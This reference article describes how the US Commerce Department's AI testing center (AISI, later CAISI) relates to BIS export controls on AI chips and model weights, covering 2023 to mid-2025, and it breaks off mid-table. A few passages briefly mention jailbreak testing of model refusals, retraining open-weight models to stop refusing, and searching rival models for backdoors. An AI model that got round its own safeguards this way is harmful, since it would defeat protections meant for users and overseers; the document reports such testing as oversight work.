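# The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and US Export Controls: AI Testing inside the Commerce Department

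## Two Commerce offices: one tests AI models, the other licenses exports

The US Department of Commerce has two offices that deal with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One is a testing center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency. Its staff test American and foreign AI models to find out what they can do and where they fail. The other is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports and writes and enforces export controls, including those on the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The testing center opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. "The center" here means that office under all three names.

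Both offices answer to the same Secretary of Commerce. This could help export officials, who have to judge how much harm a technology could do in the wrong hands, because their own department employs people who measure that. But Commerce also promotes American business, so the arrangement could at the same time lead the testers to serve trade policy.

### What NIST and the center can do

NIST measures things, publishes methods and brings companies together to write standards, which the companies may adopt or ignore. It is not a regulator, and neither NIST nor the center can block a model's release, fine anyone or order a company to hand over a model.

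The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the center's tasks. The center signs voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses rival countries' AI systems, looks for backdoors in them, and tracks international competition. The center is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a task that has little to do with measurement.

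Developers do not have to sign agreements with the center. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in 2026. Their agreements let the center test models before release, assess them after release, and conduct joint research with the companies, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping the international environment in favor of US AI, tracking strategic competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of US AI, and protecting US AI from adversaries. Export controls are not on the list, but officials who track China's progress in AI collect much of the information an export official would want.

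The clearest written link between the two offices is the last sentence of the 2025 statement, in which Commerce promised that the center would regularly "collaborate and coordinate" with other bureaus, "including BIS". The current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the task list almost word for word (with "SI" for "AI") but lacks that sentence. It lists as partners the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The omission is weak evidence that the relationship has changed, because officials can coordinate without a published commitment and the 2025 promise was a nonbinding press statement.

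### What BIS can do

BIS gets its legal power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that BIS writes and applies. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that the act, unlike earlier export control statutes, has no expiration date. Under the act's central provisions, which begin at *Authority of the President* in the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce keeps lists of controlled items and dangerous foreign buyers, requires licenses, attaches conditions to them, revokes them, and may inspect or seize goods.

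In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay a fine of about $252 million for illegally shipping about $126 million of machinery to China. The fine was twice the value of the goods and the most the statute allows, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*.

The bureau is fairly small. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013. The branch that reviews license applications grew by only one position over that period, from 217 to 218.

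Besides ordinary licensing, BIS has three instruments that matter for AI.

The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign organizations that exporters need a license to supply, and BIS usually refuses the license. An organization qualifies if officials reasonably believe that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or that there is a significant risk it will be. The End-User Review Committee decides which organizations to add. As the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) restated in a November notice, Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are State, Defense (which the notice calls War), Energy and sometimes Treasury. Adding an organization takes a majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list unless another appeals to a higher committee.

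An is-informed letter is a notice by which Commerce tells one company that a named export now needs a license. It takes effect at once, with no public rulemaking, and gives others less chance to be heard than any other tool of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under BIS regulations, even goods already in transit must stop until the exporter has a license. The End-User Review Committee can choose a letter instead of a public listing. The committee's chair then drafts the letter and a deputy assistant secretary signs it, under *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* of the Code of Federal Regulations. The statute does not seem to require a committee vote on each letter. It requires the Secretary to consult State, Defense and Energy in carrying out the act, including in setting up a process for such notices, but on a plain reading that duty covers the process and not each letter.

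The information and communications technology and services (ICTS) authority lets Commerce bar foreign adversaries' technology from being imported or sold in the United States. It rests on emergency economic powers, not on the 2018 act, and BIS has had a separate office for it since fiscal year 2022. That office concentrates on internet-connected products that handle Americans' sensitive personal data, which would seem to include a chatbot that runs on servers in China and stores Americans' conversations. The office's best-known action so far is a January 2025 rule against connected cars with certain Chinese or Russian parts.

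### How a chip license gets decided

A company needs a license to sell Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to a buyer in China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed the policy for such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. One of the conditions is that an independent third party in the United States has tested the chip's performance and security. Export policy therefore uses technical testing, but these testers examine the hardware, not what a Chinese laboratory might build with it.

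The steps that follow are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, part 750 of the regulations.

1. The exporter files the application, and a 90-day clock starts when BIS registers it.
2. Within nine days BIS checks the paperwork and the classification of the item. It then decides the case itself, sends the application back, or refers it to other departments.
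3. Defense, Energy and State have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that wants a denial must give reasons and cite the law and the regulation behind them. If it misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.
4. If the departments agree, BIS records the result. If they disagree, the case climbs the ladder below, and a department that loses at any rung has five days to appeal to the next.

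| Level | Who decides | How | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce civil servant | Alone, after weighing the departments' views; by majority vote for a few technologies | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy | Majority vote | 11 days |
| Export Administration Review Board | The four secretaries, with Commerce in the chair | Majority vote | 11 days |
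| President | The President | Alone | None stated |

The periods add up to 90 days, but few applications go through all of them. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to June 2021, later described it in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* (2021). By her account, about 1 percent of applications reach that committee, and 5 to 10 percent of its decisions go on to the next, or about five to ten of every 10,000 applications.

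At the end of the review, BIS either issues the license, often with conditions on use, or notifies the applicant that it intends to deny the application. The applicant has 20 days to reply to that notice and, after a final denial, 45 days to appeal.

A review can also take longer than ninety days, because the clock stops while BIS waits for information from the applicant, checks on the buyer abroad or seeks assurances from a foreign government. Exporters to China complain of long waits. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), an opinion piece by Imran Khalid, cites a US-China Business Council survey in which 82 percent of the firms with stuck applications said that a non-American supplier was ready to take the order. The council represents companies that want to sell, so the figure should be read with some caution, but the complaint raises a factual question that BIS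 regularly faces, which is whether the other side already has something as good.

### Whether anyone has to ask the center

The rules for reviewing export license applications give no specific role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The basic text is still President Clinton's Executive Order 12981, which the Federal Register printed as *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). It gives State, Defense, Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency the right to review any application. The regulations still name the last of these, which closed in 1999. Neither the order nor the review sections of part 750 of the Export Administration Regulations mentions NIST. The U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* records that Congress endorsed the 1995 procedure when it passed the Export Control Reform Act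 of 2018, adding only that "appropriate Federal agencies" should take part "as appropriate".

BIS may still consult any agency about any application, and the committees may invite outsiders. Kim recalled that NIST and the space agency NASA were invited to the Operating Committee, depending on the issue, though they had no vote and made no formal recommendation. Her account ends in 2021, before the center existed, so it shows only that the center's parent agency, NIST, was sometimes invited. The 1995 order also created permanent seats without a vote, which would suit a testing office fairly well. Representatives of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and of a Central Intelligence Agency center hold such seats to provide expertise, but NIST has none.

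The center arguably doesn't need its own seat, because Commerce already has one. BIS can ask for the center's view and present it as part of Commerce's position. No rule prevents this, and it is the best argument for housing the two offices in the same department. But the center's influence then depends on whether BIS chooses to ask.

The departments that review license applications have a legal right to be heard, but that right does not guarantee that BIS will keep them informed or consult them. GAO found that BIS did not give them ready access to all the relevant information about applications. Officials from those departments told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed license conditions without consulting them. BIS answered that the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms, but Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult the departments first.

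### What a model test could tell a licensing officer

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or will do. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with checkable answers. Evaluators use benchmark scores to compare models, but the scores are less exact than they look. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the questions were drawn at random from a much larger pool. The standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so another model's score of 75 may be higher only by chance. In its guidance on this problem, NIST urges evaluators to state the statistical model behind their results.

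Some evaluations measure uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Others test safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and testers try to get around the refusals with jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. The result is usually the share of attempts that worked.

A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone who has them can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, so the center can test a Chinese open-weight model without its maker's permission, as it did with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It needs an American developer's consent to test a closed model before release. Open weights also limit what a safeguard test can show, because a user can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and no developer or government can recall the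 copies.

The center's tests could help export officials in several ways. The 2018 act requires Commerce to set up a process for judging whether a foreign item is comparable in quality to a controlled American one, and available in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. For AI models, a side-by-side evaluation is about the only way to compare quality. Tests of hacking or biological skill indicate what a model could do for an adversary who obtained it. Jailbreak tests help show whether a model's refusals will hold, and so whether a company can safely offer it to customers abroad. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, argues more generally that Commerce cannot write or enforce good export controls without deep knowledge of models. It lists deciding which models or hardware might warrant controls among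 the tasks for experts with that knowledge. The federation was proposing a new laboratory for Commerce, so it had reason to emphasize the department's lack of expertise.

The argument is weaker for individual chip licenses. A licensing officer looks at the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. A benchmark can't reveal whether a trading company in Shenzhen is a front for somebody else. Kim lists what usually sends a case to the Operating Committee: doubts about a party, disputed readings of the rules, inconsistent earlier decisions and novel issues. A model tester could help with little of this, except perhaps the novel issues. Evaluation evidence seems to be useful mostly one step earlier, when officials decide which chips and models need a license and how strict the review should be. The center is most likely to have influence at that stage,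 if it has any.

### Four questions for each episode

Having a voice in a decision means being heard before it is made, with evidence that can change it. This reference uses its own four questions to test for that, and neither Commerce nor Congress has adopted them.

1. Was the center asked before the decision?
2. Did its evidence change the terms?
3. Does any rule require that it be heard?
4. Can it publish an unwelcome finding?

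Timing comes first because officials can cite a test afterwards to support a decision they had already made. It is harder to establish that a test changed the terms of a decision. The best evidence would be a license condition, a threshold or a reversal that officials attribute to a test result. Such evidence is rare because the government keeps interagency discussions closed and tells applicants little about the reasons for a decision. If the public record does not mention the center, that is therefore only weak evidence that nobody consulted it. It is easier to check whether the rules require consultation, and at the outset they do not for license applications or the Entity List. The rules are still worth checking each time, because a new statute, order or regulation could add a requirement, and because a habit of consultation can end when the officials who kept it up leave.

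The competitiveness mission would do its damage by influencing what the center publishes. The center could annoy its own department by reporting that a Chinese model performs better than US policy assumes, or annoy an American developer, whose cooperation is voluntary, by reporting that its safeguards fail.

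## 2023 to January 2025: the AI Safety Institute and the first rules on computing power

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden issued on October 30, gave the Secretary of Commerce two jobs on AI safety. The first was to work through NIST, within 270 days, to write guidelines for developing AI safely, start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, and explain how developers should red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find flaws. The second was to require, within 90 days, that companies report on the largest models and computing clusters. The order did not specify which part of Commerce would collect those reports, and the job went to BIS.

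Developers of very large models had to report what they were training or planned to train, who held the model's weights, how they protected the training process and the weights, and the results of red-team tests. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on rented machines.

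One provision of the order linked the two jobs. Companies were to report the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until that guidance existed, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. NIST would therefore have supplied the testing method, and BIS would have received the companies' results.

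The order required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence on the thresholds that determined who had to report. As with export licenses, Commerce could consult NIST but did not have to.

### What BIS asked companies

BIS collected the reports under the Defense Production Act rather than its export control powers. The 1950 law lets the President demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defense. On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent and published it for comment in the Federal Register (2024).

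Each quarter, a company would have to email BIS if it planned to cross one of the thresholds in the next six months. BIS would send back questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven more days to answer any follow-up questions. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds, and that answering would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

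The law BIS was using required it to explain why the defense industry needed this information. BIS argued that military manufacturers would have to build advanced models into their products to stay competitive internationally, that the government might need to stimulate the development of such models, and that unreliable or easily hacked models would be of little use in defense. It listed the risk that adversaries and terrorists might misuse the models last. The reporting duty began as a safety measure, but by 2024 the same administration that had put "safety" in the center's name had given it a competitiveness rationale.

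The proposed rule's list of topics closely follows the order's, but its item on the results of "relevant AI red-team testing" omits the clause about NIST's guidance. BIS may just have been shortening the text, and the order still applied. But the proposal did not provide for passing the results to the center, and BIS would have treated everything companies submitted as confidential, so the center's staff would probably have had to ask for the results.

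BIS never finished the rule. President Trump rescinded the underlying order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### What the center did meanwhile

Commerce announced the center, then called the AI Safety Institute, two days after Biden signed the order. Its early work was on measurement. In a 2023 notice, NIST invited outside organizations to join a consortium that would help build "a new measurement science" for safe AI. The center also drafted voluntary guidelines on how developers should keep people from misusing powerful models. It announced the second draft in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* and took comments until March 15, 2025.

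On August 29, 2024, the center signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to give the center access to major new models before and after their release, and to work with it on research into measuring and reducing risks. The center would suggest ways to make the models safer. By the end of the year, the center and its British counterpart had published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

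Commerce was now dealing with the leading developers through two offices with very different powers. BIS could force a company to answer questions, but received only written answers. The center could test the model directly for as long as the company was willing. Together they could have checked a company's reported red-team results against the government's own tests. That would have been about the best use of having both offices in one department, but there is no public sign that they did it.

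In November 2024 Commerce set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), chaired by the center. The other founding members came from Defense, Energy and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. Leaving out BIS made some sense, because the taskforce's job was to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and BIS doesn't test models. But Defense and Energy both review export license applications, so the center's findings could have reached a licensing decision more easily through those two departments than through BIS, even though BIS and the center are both part of Commerce.

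### How much computing 10^26 operations is

Under the order, developers had to report any model that took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations to train. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition. The proposed rule counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so a company couldn't halve its total by counting the pair as one.

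Engineers commonly estimate the total for a language model as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are mostly the model's weights and the tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text comes to about 1.02 × 10^26, just over the line.

The time this takes depends on the chips. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip in 2024, can do at most about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. In practice it is idle much of the time while data reaches it, so a realistic rate is about 4 × 10^14.

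1. Divide 10^26 operations by 4 × 10^14 per second, which gives 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
2. Divide by the 86,400 seconds in a day, which gives about 2.9 million chip-days.
3. Divide by 30,000 chips, which gives about 96 days.

With 100,000 chips the same run takes about 29 days.

The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s by the same 16-bit measure. A company could therefore spend three months training a reportable model on 30,000 chips without owning a reportable cluster.

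A threshold like this has several advantages. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before starting it, so officials can ask questions in advance. Outsiders can estimate the total fairly well from the number of chips. Small firms can't afford enough computing to cross the threshold by accident. And more computing has generally meant more capable models, so the threshold picks out the models officials most need to examine.

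But the order defined the models of concern by their abilities, such as helping a non-expert make a chemical weapon or finding and exploiting software flaws, and the reporting threshold, a count of operations, measured none of those abilities. Two models with the same operation count can differ a lot because of their data and training methods. Methods also improve, so a later model can match an earlier one with less computing. The order made one allowance for small but dangerous models by setting a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for those trained mainly on biological sequence data.

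In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Hodan Omaar (2024) of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to using computing thresholds in a reporting requirement. A badly placed threshold does fairly little harm there. A company files an unnecessary form, or BIS misses a model that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation may hear about anyway. The same threshold can do more harm when it decides who needs an export license, because a mistake can block a harmless sale or let a dangerous model go abroad.

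### The AI Diffusion Framework

BIS used the number this way in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. Its new rule, announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), covered advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of advanced AI models. Earlier chip controls had mainly targeted China, but this rule required a license for every destination, with exceptions that depended largely on where the buyer and its parent company had their headquarters.

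| Buyer's home | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Mostly no license needed | Mostly no license needed, if the site meets security rules |
| Most other countries | Approval likely up to a national quota, then denial | Denial likely |
| China, Russia, other arms-embargoed countries, and Macau | Denial likely | Denial likely |

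An American or allied company could also keep its own model weights in a country in the middle group, if it met the security rules there.

*BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, gives the quotas. Each country in the middle group could receive chips with a total processing performance of 790 million. A chip's score on this measure is its top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800, so the quota came to about 50,000 H100s. A country could double its quota by giving the US government certain assurances. A single buyer could also get about 1,700 H100s a year without a license.

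A country that put all 50,000 chips in its quota into one cluster could finish a training run at the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 58 days. A buyer with 1,700 chips would need more than four and a half years. The quota would have let a country train a model at the threshold, but kept it well behind American companies with much larger clusters. BIS planned for a similar gap when it set limits for foreign data center companies with special authorization. Those limits were about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size BIS expected the most advanced models to need, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025).

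The control on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS left out open-weight models, since anyone could already download them. It also claimed authority over closed models that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled chips. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this, or that foreign developers would know about it.

The control on model weights had little immediate effect. Perkins Coie put the threshold at roughly double the computing power used to train the most advanced models of the time, so no existing model needed a license. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days before the deadline BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

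### Whether the center's tests shaped the framework

Nothing in the public record shows that they did. BIS's announcement gives chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance as reasons for the rule. The center was already testing for some of these dangers, but the announcement does not mention the center or NIST, and it cites no test of any model.

The threshold can't have come from the center's tests, because Biden had put it in his order before the center existed. At most, the tests could have persuaded BIS to keep it, but BIS's stated reason was that computing is "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. If the threshold was double the largest training runs of the time, the center had probably never tested a model that the control covered.

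The closest thing to a link is on the Bureau of Industry and Security's web page about the rule, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The page's list of public statements includes a speech that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave at the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. Officials evidently saw AI safety and export controls as connected, but the speech doesn't show that test results informed the rule.

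The center's staff may still have told BIS privately what models could do, since Gibson Dunn describes the rule as the product of a long process across many agencies. But the rule's main terms were based on quotas, where companies were headquartered and counts of computing operations, and officials could have set all of them without testing any models.

One part of the rule did require comparing models. A closed model above the threshold was exempt from control if it was less powerful than the best open-weight model, because there is little point in guarding something worse than what anyone can download. To decide this, the rule compared the number of operations used to train the closed model with the minimum needed to match the best open one. Estimating that minimum requires first measuring the open model's performance. This was work for the center, but BIS's announcement did not assign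 it to anyone.

NIST's older work on computer security had a more visible effect. Data centers that wanted special authorization had to meet FedRAMP High, a federal standard for cloud security that builds on NIST's list of security controls. BIS could write this into a regulation because NIST had already published detailed requirements that an auditor can check. The center had nothing comparable for dangerous capabilities. Its guidelines on misuse were still a draft. Justia's *National Institute of Standards and Technology 2025* (2025) dates the notice asking for comments on them to January 15, 2025, the day BIS formally published the framework.

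### The senators who weighed other homes for the job

Some in Congress had already asked whether Commerce was the right place for this work. In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework for overseeing the most advanced models, limited to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but covered only models that were also general-purpose or meant for work in one of those four fields. Developers would have to notify an overseer before training such a model and get a license before releasing it. Sellers of computing hardware would have to report large purchases and check their customers. The overseer would thus have needed both the center's testing skills and BIS's experience with licenses and chips.

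The senators offered four possible homes for it. Their only argument for Commerce was that the department could use NIST and BIS. For the Department of Energy, they cited its expertise in high-performance computing, its national laboratories, and its deep experience with restricted data, classified information and national security. A committee of several agencies, modeled on the one that reviews foreign investment, could bring together specialists from each. A new agency might make sense, they said, because the risks did not fit neatly within any existing agency.

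The senators gave no reasons against Commerce, but some can be inferred from what they wrote about the alternatives. Energy was used to handling classified information, and the risks reached well beyond Commerce's usual business. They did not raise the more obvious objection that Commerce promotes the industry it would regulate. They may not have seen this as a drawback, because they wanted to preserve America's lead in AI as well as reduce the dangers.

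By December 2024 the four had chosen Commerce. They and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which would have given the job to a new Commerce office, separate from BIS and NIST and with its own under secretary. The office would design a test for dangerous capabilities, and developers would run it and send in the results. The office could take up to 90 days to review a model and could forbid its release if the developer had not done enough about the risks.

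The bill would also have created duties that neither the order nor the framework contained. BIS, NIST and six other agencies would each have had to lend the new office at least one employee for a year or more, and the office would have had to work with them to design the test. At least every two years, the Secretary would have had to send Congress any recommended changes to the definition of a covered model, based on what models could do. The bill would have allowed but not required NIST to offer technical help through the center.

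The sponsors introduced the bill on December 19, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it expired without a vote.

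## January to July 2025: the Safety Institute becomes CAISI

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, as one of 78 revocations listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The list also included orders on Covid vaccination for federal workers and sanctions over the West Bank. Trump's stated reasons concerned diversity programs, the border, climate policy and the burden of regulation, and none was specific to AI.

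The revocation removed the basis for BIS's reporting rule but did not abolish the center, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. Three days later Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which put the center's future in doubt. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It required three presidential advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan within 180 days. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

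### Staff losses in the spring

The center's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on February 5. She had overseen the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). The following week, the center's staff did not take part in an international AI summit in Paris.

Reports of mass dismissals followed. Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) put the planned cuts at 497 people, or about 15 percent of NIST's staff, and described the center as "gutted". On the same day, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported only that the center's staff "could" face cuts and that officials had not settled how many people would go. The plan was to dismiss probationary employees, who are typically in their first year or two in a job. The center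 was only about 15 months old, so most of the people it had hired were probably at risk.

The dismissals in March were much smaller. Axios (2025) reported that NIST fired 73 probationary employees on March 3. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that run the government's semiconductor subsidies, and none of the 73 were technical staff. At most 31 of them could therefore have worked at the center, and none of those could have been testers. In late May, Axios wrote that the center had narrowly avoided major cuts. But in October, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) stated that "many employees" of the center and the semiconductor office had lost their jobs earlier in the year, without giving a number.

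These accounts are hard to reconcile. The March report is more specific and appeared within a day of the dismissals, so it deserves more weight, but it would not have included people who resigned or who left later. The center certainly lost its director and probably kept most of its technical staff.

The new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had given mixed signals. At his confirmation hearing he called NIST "an essential hub of knowledge", Fortune reported, and praised its scientists' understanding of AI. But he also told senators he would review the department's AI work.

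### BIS drops the Diffusion Framework

On May 13 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Framework, Biden's licensing rule for advanced chips and model weights. Its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have burdened American companies and stifled innovation, and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule in the meantime.

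Neither reason depends on what AI models can do. BIS did not argue, for example, that the computing threshold was in the wrong place or that the most capable models were less dangerous than Biden's officials had thought. The center's tests could have supported or undermined either claim. BIS promised a replacement rule, but its announcement did not say when the rule would come or what it would contain, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted.

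The decision also removed the framework's exemption for closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. That exemption was the only export rule that would have required someone to measure models.

BIS issued three pieces of guidance on the same day, which the law firm Reed Smith summarized:

- Exporters may need a license for advanced chips if they know that the buyer will use them to train AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China or another arms-embargoed country. This applies even if the buyer only rents the chips through a cloud company.
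- Sellers should look for signs that a buyer will pass chips on to someone else, such as a sudden jump in orders, a residential address, or a data center without the equipment to run them. They should take extra care with data centers that can supply more than 10 megawatts to servers containing such chips.
- Anyone who uses Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips risks penalties, because BIS presumes that Huawei developed or made them in violation of US export controls.

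A model tester could contribute little to any of this, as with individual chip licenses. The center could examine a finished Chinese model for military uses, but only after the developer had used the chips.

### Lutnick's June statement

The planned new name changed shortly before the announcement. On May 29, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration planned to keep the word "safety" in the name, and that an early draft of the press release gave the center largely the same responsibilities as before. On June 3, Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

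He explained the choice that evening at a black-tie dinner in Washington. According to The Georgetown Dish's *Washington Dresses Up for AI*, he told the guests that AI safety was "sort of an opinion-based model", whereas Commerce was "the standards department". He said the center would not regulate, and that companies would come to it voluntarily and could then tell customers that someone had checked their model.

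In the same speech, Lutnick described his plans for selling American AI technology abroad. Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the host's account of the evening, quotes him saying that allies could invest in data centers if approved American companies ran both the buildings and the cloud services. In the published excerpts, he does not connect this export policy to the testing policy he also presented.

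The table compares the center's earlier work with the tasks in the June statement.

| Task | Before June 2025 | June 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary, with OpenAI and Anthropic | Still voluntary, and open to outside evaluators too |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Included cyber and biological risks | Unclassified tests of "demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical ones |
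| Guidelines | Drafts on preventing misuse of powerful models | Guidelines on measuring and improving security, and help with voluntary industry standards |
| Making models safer | Suggested improvements to developers | No separate task, though the security guidelines cover part of it |
| Work with other agencies | Taskforce with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies |
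| Work abroad | Joint tests with Britain and a network of safety institutes | Opposing burdensome foreign regulation and securing US dominance of international standards |
| Rival countries' AI | No announced task | Assessing adversaries' systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of competition |
| Backdoors and foreign influence | No announced task | Looking for both in adversaries' systems |

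The center stayed inside NIST. The voluntary agreements and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, which were the core of its technical work, continued almost unchanged.

Above all, Commerce dropped safety as a goal. The strategic vision that NIST published for the center in May 2024 gave two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The June 2025 statement uses the word "safety" only in the center's old name, and its list of tasks refers to security. Security covers what a criminal or a foreign government might do with a model or to it, while safety also covers harm that involves no enemy, such as a medical chatbot recommending the wrong dose. The British government had made a similar change in February, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would no longer work on bias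 and disinformation.

The word "demonstrable" may have narrowed the work further. It favors dangers that a tester can show today over those that researchers expect from later models. But the statement introduces its three examples with "such as", so the center could still study other dangers.

Lutnick's explanation of the change is confusing. He complained in the statement that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence, he promised to keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory. Lutnick's complaint also overstates the power of a center whose guidelines were voluntary.

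The center could compare American and Chinese models with much the same methods as before, since this is still measurement. But its new tasks also include opposing foreign regulation, which is advocacy. A foreign government that received the center's technical advice on AI would now have reason to wonder whether American companies' interests had shaped it.

### Where BIS comes in the statement

In its statement, the Department of Commerce told the center to coordinate with other agencies to develop evaluation methods and carry out evaluations, but it did not name BIS among them. The statement ends with a promise to coordinate with BIS and other Commerce bureaus, but gives no purpose for that coordination.

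This was still more than the center had had in writing before. Commerce committed the center to coordinating with BIS, but did not commit BIS to consulting the center before it wrote a rule or decided on a license. In slides for its advisory committee that same month, NIST (2025) shortened the promise to working with "other Commerce bureaus". That may have been only to save space, but officials who saw the link with BIS as a main purpose of the reform would probably have kept BIS's name.

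### What the AI Action Plan assigns

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, a day after the 180-day deadline. The plan recommends actions for federal agencies, most of them without deadlines. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the copy in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, names CAISI in 17 of these actions, one of which is repeated word for word. The office, which had expected to lose much of its staff in February, now had work in all three parts of the plan.

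| Action | CAISI's part |
|---|---|
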